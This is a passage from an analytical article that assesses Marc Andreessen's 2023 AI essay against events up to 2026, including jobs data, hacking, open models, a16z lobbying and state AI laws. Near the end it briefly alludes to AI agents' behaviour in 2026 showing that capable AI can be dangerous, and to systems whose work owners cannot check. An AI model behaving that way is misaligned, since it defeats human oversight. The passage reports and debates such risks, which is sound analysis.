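| Price falls, demand rises less | $12 | 150 | 7.5 | $240 |
| Price stays the same | $20 | 100 | 5 | $400 |

The fallacy is to assume that the world needs exactly 100 pages a day, which would mean five lost jobs in every case. But jobs can disappear even if demand grows. At $12 a page, customers have to want at least 200 pages a day to keep all ten translators busy. If they want only 150, they spend $1,800 a day on translation instead of $2,000. The other $200 will support some work elsewhere, as Andreessen says, though perhaps not for translators.

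He goes further and claims that technology generally adds jobs within the industry that adopts it. Farming is a counterexample, since roughly four in ten American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than one in fifty do now. Jacobs liked this part of the essay better than the rest ("Yay! More of this, please!"), but he said Andreessen should have claimed only that technology makes new jobs possible when it destroys old ones. Andreessen would then have had to ask whether the new jobs were as satisfying.

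The last row of the table is awkward for Andreessen because his mechanism for creating jobs starts with falling prices. Genre and Parpais reported on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to bring greater productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, their customers won't gain the spending power that Andreessen expects from lower prices. Competitors may force prices down anyway, and owners who keep the extra profit may spend or invest it, which would also create work. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, treats replacement and extra demand as opposing forces and calls the net effect still uncertain.

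### If AI did all the work

Andreessen also considers a world in which machines replace all existing human labour. He says prices would drop to almost nothing, demand would surge, and entrepreneurs would employ "as many people and AI as they could". If AI then took the new jobs as well, the cycle would repeat.

But suppose AI can translate a page as well as a person, without human help, for $1. A translator who does 10 pages a day without AI can then earn at most $10 a day, because no customer will pay a person more than the AI charge. Demand for a million more pages wouldn't raise that limit, since AI would translate those for $1 each too. Andreessen argues that employers pay workers according to what they add to production. By that reasoning, wages rise when AI makes a translator more productive, but collapse when AI can do the same work alone for $1 a page.

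A translator can keep their wage by moving to other work that people still do better or more cheaply than machines, or that customers prefer a person to do. Someone who can earn $150 a day caring for the elderly will do that, though the pay may fall if many former translators do the same. Wages could hold up even if AI were better at everything, provided that AI was scarce. If the computing time for one page could earn $15 in drug design, its owner wouldn't sell it to a translation customer for $1, and the human translator could charge nearly $15. Economists call this comparative advantage. It stops protecting wages once firms can add enough chips and power to bring the price of a page back to $1, and AI and robots can do the care work just as cheaply.

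Low prices would reduce the harm, but $10 a day is enough to live on only if housing, food and energy also become very cheap. We can't judge from Andreessen's historical record whether they would, or whether people would still have work to move to, because earlier machines always left plenty of things that people did better.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

In May 2026, Andreessen still preferred the milder case. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that people should think of AI less as a replacement than as "cognitive augmentation", according to a16z's summary. By then, economists had several years of employment data in which to look for both effects.

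In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no evidence of widespread job losses. They used anonymised records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample included between 3.5 and 5 million employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks were to language models. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

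Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. After 2022, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left a 19% shortfall in the exposed occupations compared with what employment would have been had it kept pace with the rest, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than losing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks in a worker's place. Where they use it to help the worker, employment was flat or rising, so both of Andreessen's possibilities seem to be real.

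Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, which is early for an effect of ChatGPT, since it was released on November 30 of that year.

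In France, *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, also found the change in hiring. It compared more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people had fallen more in the occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily perform or assist. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the drop at 75,000 contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. However, fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Part of the drop in hiring may therefore have occurred because people were staying in their jobs.

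Statistics Canada was more sceptical, finding in a study that young people may be having more trouble getting work but that AI is not necessarily to blame, as CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), so at least part of the decline probably has another cause.

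So far, these results support Andreessen on total employment. They are less reassuring about careers, because a firm that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of experienced people, and high total employment does little for a young person who can't get a first job. Economists also disagree about how much AI will raise productivity. Models by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, produce far lower estimates than Brynjolfsson's, according to Fortune (2026). If Acemoglu is right, the boom Andreessen predicts won't happen, but mass unemployment is also less likely.

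### Who gets the gains

Andreessen says the fear of inequality repeats Marx's mistake. He argues that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, so prices fall until everyone has it. His example is Tesla, which sold an expensive sports car first and used the money to develop cheaper models. He says customers capture most of the value, and he links to a summary of work by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that American innovators kept about 2% of the gains from their innovations.

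This has held up fairly well as a prediction about who would get to use AI. In 2023 he could point to free chatbots from Microsoft and Google. Companies still offer free versions, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without paying its developer for each use. But sellers don't always want the widest market when a product can do damage. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced two versions of the same underlying model. Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

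The larger difficulty is that people can use a product without getting a share of the income from it. A translator who loses $200 a day and gets a free chatbot is still poorer. In Andreessen's own example, selling cars to a wide market made Elon Musk the richest man in the world. Jacobs quoted the journalist David Streitfeld, who said that those getting rich from AI were "pretty much the ones who are already rich". Even 2% of an enormous gain could make a few people very rich, and the French firms that plan to keep their prices steady evidently hope to keep more than that.

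Andreessen thinks inequality is a problem, but he blames it on housing, education and health care, sectors that resist new technology. A cheap AI tutor or medical adviser could help a poor family more than a rich one. But if those sectors stay expensive, as he fears, falling prices elsewhere will help displaced workers less than his jobs argument assumes.

### Crime and defence

Andreessen accepts only the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He thinks a ban would be hopeless, because AI is mathematics and code that anyone can learn from free courses, and enforcing a ban would take a world government that monitored every computer. He would instead have the authorities use existing laws to prevent or prosecute hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons. He also wants defenders to use AI, for example to protect networks or to build systems that verify real videos with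 cryptographic signatures.

Andreessen's case against a ban doesn't show that existing laws are enough. Governments outlaw murder and also restrict who may buy explosives, because a trial comes too late to save the victim, and an attacker abroad may never be tried. Requiring developers to test whether a model helps people make pathogens would be a similar restriction, and far less than a world government.

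Hacking has since provided a partial test. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks rose even though hacking was already a crime. But the Centre also said that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. That supports Andreessen's confidence in defence if organisations follow good practice, but many with old software and small budgets don't.

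AI can help defenders too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. A proof can rule out a kind of error for every input it covers, while ordinary testing tries only some inputs. Such work used to take experts years, and verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years. The new guarantees are narrow, however. One type establishes that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is valuable, but it doesn't prevent break-ins that use stolen passwords.

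Andreessen's argument is also strongest for software, because defenders can send a patch to millions of machines within hours. Vaccines take longer to make and distribute, so success against hackers would be weak evidence that AI can protect people from an engineered disease.

### China and open models

Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI the "single greatest risk". He says the Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that system abroad through 5G networks, loans and apps such as TikTok. In response, he adopts a slogan from Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." The argument seems to have persuaded people in Washington. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, reported his account that the conversations changed once China was the subject.

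This goal fits badly with his demand that open-source AI face no regulatory barriers "whatsoever". Chinese companies and the Chinese army can download an open-weight model as easily as Americans can, so an American laboratory that published its best model would give away much of its lead.

By 2026 American companies were also downloading Chinese models. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported that November that startups and large firms were adopting them because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairmen cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted the government to bar the models from federal contract work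 and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

Andreessen's plan gives reasons both for and against barring Chinese open models. A ban would be a regulatory barrier to open source, which he opposes, but American dependence on Chinese AI would hardly be the Western dominance he wants. His easiest solution is to build up American open models, though Chinese developers could download those too. He could also argue, correctly, that an open-weight model is less threatening than TikTok because a company can run it on its own machines without sending data to Beijing. But that undermines his picture of Chinese AI as one centralised system of command and control. Developers may also have trained something unwelcome into the model, such as political censorship or a tendency to write insecure code, and running it locally would not remove that.

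Patel feared that Chinese developers would neglect alignment. One could reply that an authoritarian state has more reason than anyone to want obedient AI. Chinese rules issued in 2023, for example, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". But wanting obedient AI is not enough if engineers don't know how to build it. They can train a chatbot to avoid the subject of Tiananmen Square without learning how to control a far more capable agent.

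If Chinese engineers learned to align AI, Patel's fear would be less justified and Andreessen's more so, because the party would have a reliable tool for surveillance. Andreessen's fear therefore depends on alignment being a real technical achievement, which he overlooked when he treated alignment as a dispute about speech. And if engineers in neither country know how to align AI yet, racing to build it as fast as they can leaves them less time to learn.

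## The essay's part in accelerationism and AI policy

By December 2026 the American government had done some of what Andreessen asked for in 2023 and some of what he had argued against. It is hard to tell how much the essay influenced either. Andreessen is a major investor and political donor who knows several officials, and he would have had influence over AI policy even if he had never written about it. A later text that names the essay at least shows that its author knew of it. The essay may have played no part when the same people reappear or someone else makes a similar proposal.

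### Summer 2023

The essay spread at first through interviews about it. Andreessen told Aarthi and Sriram that he waits to write until he is so frustrated that his head is about to explode. Critics were also quick to discuss the essay. A writer at Disconnect, a newsletter hostile to the technology industry, saw the essay as a new story to replace a16z's earlier promotion of cryptocurrency.

In July The Free Press, an online publication founded by the journalist Bari Weiss, reprinted Andreessen's essay as *AI Will Save the World*. The next day it ran *Rage Against the Machine* by the English novelist Paul Kingsnorth and presented the two essays as competing views. Kingsnorth, who had already published a longer version on his own site, doesn't mention Andreessen. He asks whether something supernatural might be entering the world through computers, and borrows the figure of Ahriman, a spirit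 of cold calculation, from the occultist Rudolf Steiner. He thinks the digital revolution is a spiritual crisis, though he doesn't accept Steiner's theology. His remedy is self-denial, from strict limits on screen time to smashing one's smartphone with a hammer.

The pairing with Kingsnorth's essay suited Andreessen because he had called his opponents a religious cult. One reader of The Free Press complained that Kingsnorth had confirmed the charge too easily and that Sam Harris had argued the other side better. Anyone who read only these two essays would have heard from a technologist and a mystic, but would have missed the argument that a program could pursue a harmful goal without being alive.

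### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a list of beliefs, most beginning "We believe". It doesn't mention his June essay, but Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* described the manifesto as building on the essay's claims, and *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) introduced it as the successor to Andreessen's "June screed".

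Much of "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" repeats the June essay in shorter sentences. Andreessen says again that intelligence improves everything, that falling prices amount to a raise, that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, and that Frankenstein and the Terminator have frightened people. But AI is now one subject among several. He also wants a thousandfold increase in energy use and a population of 50 billion or more. The June essay called China the greatest risk, while the manifesto has only a line about "autocratic rivals". The manifesto also describes AI as "literally making sand think". Andreessen doesn't reconcile this with his claim in June that AI would never develop a mind and would no more come alive than a toaster.

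The manifesto adds a section on enemies. Andreessen says they are bad ideas, not bad people, which is an improvement on calling researchers paid doomers. He lists "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign". A few paragraphs later, he attributes resentment, bitterness and rage to the people who hold these ideas. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* pointed out that a16z has a written code of ethics and that Meta, where he is a board member, employs many people to work on trust and safety. The article said Andreessen would have made a powerful case if he had stopped before the list.

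Andreessen also argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". Lives lost to delay do count, and people who want a pause should say how many they would accept. But the murder charge depends on how dangerous AI is. About 60 million people die each year, and extinction would kill about 8 billion. On the very generous assumption that AI would prevent all deaths, a one-year delay would lose 60 million lives. It would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). If AI would prevent only one death in ten, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough.

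This counts only people alive today, and nobody knows how much a delay would reduce the risk, if at all. Still, someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could favour a delay to save lives. Andreessen can call a delay murder only because he puts the chance near zero, a view he based on the category-error argument in the June essay.

### Effective accelerationism

The manifesto openly endorses "accelerationism", which Andreessen defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". The British philosopher Nick Land had developed one version of accelerationism in the 1990s, and Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from him. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022, a year before the June essay. Its founders wrote under pseudonyms and argued, partly from thermodynamics, that life and intelligence tend to spread and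 use more energy, and that people should help them do so.

Andreessen's June essay expressed views similar to e/acc's but didn't use the name. His October manifesto listed two of the movement's leading accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, at the top of its "patron saints". The movement therefore influenced Andreessen, who neither founded it nor supplied its theory, though he gave it a famous supporter and an audience far beyond Twitter. Some of its members were fairly relaxed about machines eventually succeeding people, but Andreessen took a more conventional view, writing in the manifesto that "all the machines work for us".

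The political journalist Matthew Yglesias objected in his newsletter, Slow Boring, that general enthusiasm for technology doesn't settle what to do about any particular technology. His examples included tactical nuclear weapons, which he was glad nobody can buy at Walmart, and cheap fentanyl. One of his readers replied that few techno-optimists believe every invention is good. More likely, the reader said, they believe that governments can't predict which inventions will be harmful, or can't stop other people from making them, and so do better to encourage invention and regulate its uses.

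That position is more defensible than anything in the manifesto, and most countries treat chemistry in a similar way. It works less well for an invention that could do irreversible harm before anybody has regulated its use, and people who worry about human extinction think AI might be such an invention.

### From writing to lobbying

Axios reported in October 2023 that Andreessen had the attention of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and would be a star guest at Schumer's next forum on AI. The June essay may have helped him get the invitation, though as a famous investor he hardly needed the help.

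In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda*, which called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, or "Little Tech." They promised to support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who didn't, regardless of party. They turned the essay's bootlegger argument into a lobbying position, writing that large companies use regulatory capture to create rules that startups cannot overcome. They also reused the manifesto's line about the motto of every monopoly, "We don't care, because we don't have to."

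a16z was already applying it in California. A bill called SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophes. The firm argued that this would punish open-source developers, who can't control what others do with a model after its release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He had heard from many opponents, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, so the veto can't be put down to a16z alone.

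The two founders also announced on a podcast in July 2024 that they were backing Donald Trump. They gave policy reasons, mainly the Biden administration's treatment of AI, cryptocurrency and startups. Andreessen later said that officials had told him not to bother funding AI startups, because the government intended to keep the technology in the hands of a few large companies. If his account is right, the government was planning the kind of cartel he had warned of. Mike Masnick, who writes for the blog Techdirt and dislikes both men, pointed out that they had also complained on the podcast of trying and failing to meet Joe Biden, whereas Trump had met them. Both reasons may have been sincere, but neither has much to do with an essay published the year before.

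After winning the election, Trump named Sriram Krishnan senior White House policy adviser on AI in December 2024. Krishnan had been a partner at a16z when he and his wife, Aarthi Ramamurthy, interviewed Andreessen about the essay. He therefore knew its arguments well, and he is the closest personal link between the essay and the government. But his work at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter, or the help he gave Elon Musk after Musk bought Twitter, could also explain the appointment.

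The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for American dominance in AI, encouraged open-weight models and told agencies to remove regulations that got in the way, all of which Andreessen had wanted. It doesn't cite him. a16z had submitted a proposal, but so had more than 10,000 others, and the plan includes things he hadn't asked for, such as government tests of advanced models for national-security risks and research into controlling them. The case that the essay influenced the plan rests on the similarities between them and on the presence of a few of his associates.

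### Overriding the states

The next dispute was over federal preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Andreessen had not discussed it in the June essay. a16z argued that a startup can't afford to follow fifty sets of rules, which is a fair point about laws that apply to small companies. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

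That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) credits a16z with successfully pushing for the order. Johnston's group, the Midas Project, campaigns against the firm, but a16z was open about what it wanted. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, and Congress had not passed a law preempting them by December 2026.

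While Trump was considering the order, Robert Wright asked in Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* whether people like Andreessen deserved to be trusted with the decision. He cited the June essay and the manifesto, then turned to a podcast on which Andreessen discussed the fear that AI will concentrate power in a few companies or governments. Andreessen answered that AI was proving "hyperdemocratizing", because some 600 million people already used it. Wright compared him to a student who thinks *1984* is cheerful because everyone gets a free television. He argued that wide use would create the power, because if hundreds of millions of people rely on a chatbot for advice, whoever controls it can influence what they buy and how they vote.

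Wright is correct that the number of users doesn't answer the worry. Andreessen doesn't seem to have replied, but his own essay contains a better answer, that competition and open models would keep anyone from controlling all the chatbots. The strength of that answer depends on how many companies can afford to make a leading model. Wright concludes that Andreessen is neither dumb nor consciously dishonest, and quotes Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to understand something when one's salary depends on not understanding it. Andreessen had said much the same of AI safety researchers.

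### Leading the Future

In August 2025 a16z's founders and allies turned to elections through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. Super PACs are political funds that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen and Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. Public First, a rival network with large backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

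The network followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that a16z had also helped to finance. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a very large sum, punishing a few opponents and rewarding friends in both parties. Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent even more to support him. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries that year, and by Sledge's count over two-fifths of it went to supporting or opposing Bores.

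Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so if the spending was meant to keep an advocate of regulation out of the seat, it failed.

After that the network mostly avoided close races. It spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who also lost. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future had started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million.

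White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that such funds can still advertise a high success rate because they give small sums to many candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Republicans did badly nearly everywhere that November, so the losses are weak evidence about voters' opinions of AI and better evidence that the money couldn't overcome a bad year. Some donors seem to have drawn that lesson already. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman told his staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, as Stan reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

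### The plan in December 2026

Set against the law as it stood three and a half years later, Andreessen's five points had fared unevenly.

| What Andreessen wanted in 2023 | The United States in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Big companies build as fast as they can, with no protection from competition | No developer needs a licence, but the largest have duties under state laws and voluntary federal commitments |
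| Startups build freely | The main duties in California and New York apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| No regulatory barriers to open source | Federal policy favours open models, but the state laws don't exempt a large developer that releases one |
| Governments and companies use AI for defence | Federal policy supports this, alongside safety tests |
| Western dominance | An official aim |

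California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois goes further and will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

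Then Trump, whom Andreessen had supported, also asked for auditors. On 29 September 2026 he and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Companies can still build quickly under the accord, and courts can't enforce it as they would a statute. But Andreessen treated the fears behind such measures as hysteria in 2023, and a Republican White House now takes them seriously enough to set deadlines.

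### Who the bootleggers were

Andreessen predicted that the heads of big AI companies would use reformers' sincere fears to win rules that shut out smaller rivals. This looked plausible in May 2023, when Altman had just suggested licences to the Senate. But the big companies then mostly opposed the reformers openly. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and two years after suggesting licences, Altman told senators that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

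Anthropic fits the prediction better. It cautiously supported SB 1047 after amendments, endorsed SB 53 and has paid for a campaign for safeguards. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. But the laws Anthropic supported apply to Anthropic and not to startups, so they can't work in the way Andreessen described. Anthropic might gain some advantage over its large competitors, since a company that already writes safety reports can more easily comply with a law requiring them. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at a16z, granted that SB 53's drafters had considered startups' needs but still warned that the law could entrench the biggest companies. That had not happened by December 2026, but it could if legislators lower the thresholds or if investors and customers come to expect every developer to pay for an audit.

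a16z's own part was closer to that of the brewers, who fought Prohibition because it would close their business. There is nothing disreputable about that. But the firm campaigned in the name of Little Tech while sharing a political fund with the president of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies in the world and one in which a16z had bought shares. If a large company was sheltering behind more sympathetic people in this fight, the sympathetic people were the startups.

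### Andreessen in 2026

Andreessen has kept most of his 2023 position. In Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, he still expected AI's long-run effects to be overwhelmingly positive and still worried about censorship, centralised power and China. A month later, in Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), *Beyond P(doom)*, he argued that AI's largest economic effects were yet to come and that many of the biggest obstacles were institutional, such as regulation and a shortage of infrastructure.

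His description of the technology has changed more. In June 2023, he called AI a "technical development" that responds to prompts, Fortune reported. By the time of the Rogan interview, he believed it had reached artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly that it could match people at most intellectual work. Hale (2026) quotes him as saying "We crossed that about 3 months ago".

If Andreessen is right that general intelligence is already here, he can fairly point out that human-level AI arrived without killing anyone. Patel and others were worried mainly about what comes afterwards, when systems surpass people and their owners can no longer check their work. The behaviour of agents in 2026 has undermined Andreessen's earlier reason for thinking that no AI, however capable, could be dangerous in that way. His remaining reason for calm, that the world is messy and will change slowly, is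 harder to rely on if he thinks general intelligence has already arrived.
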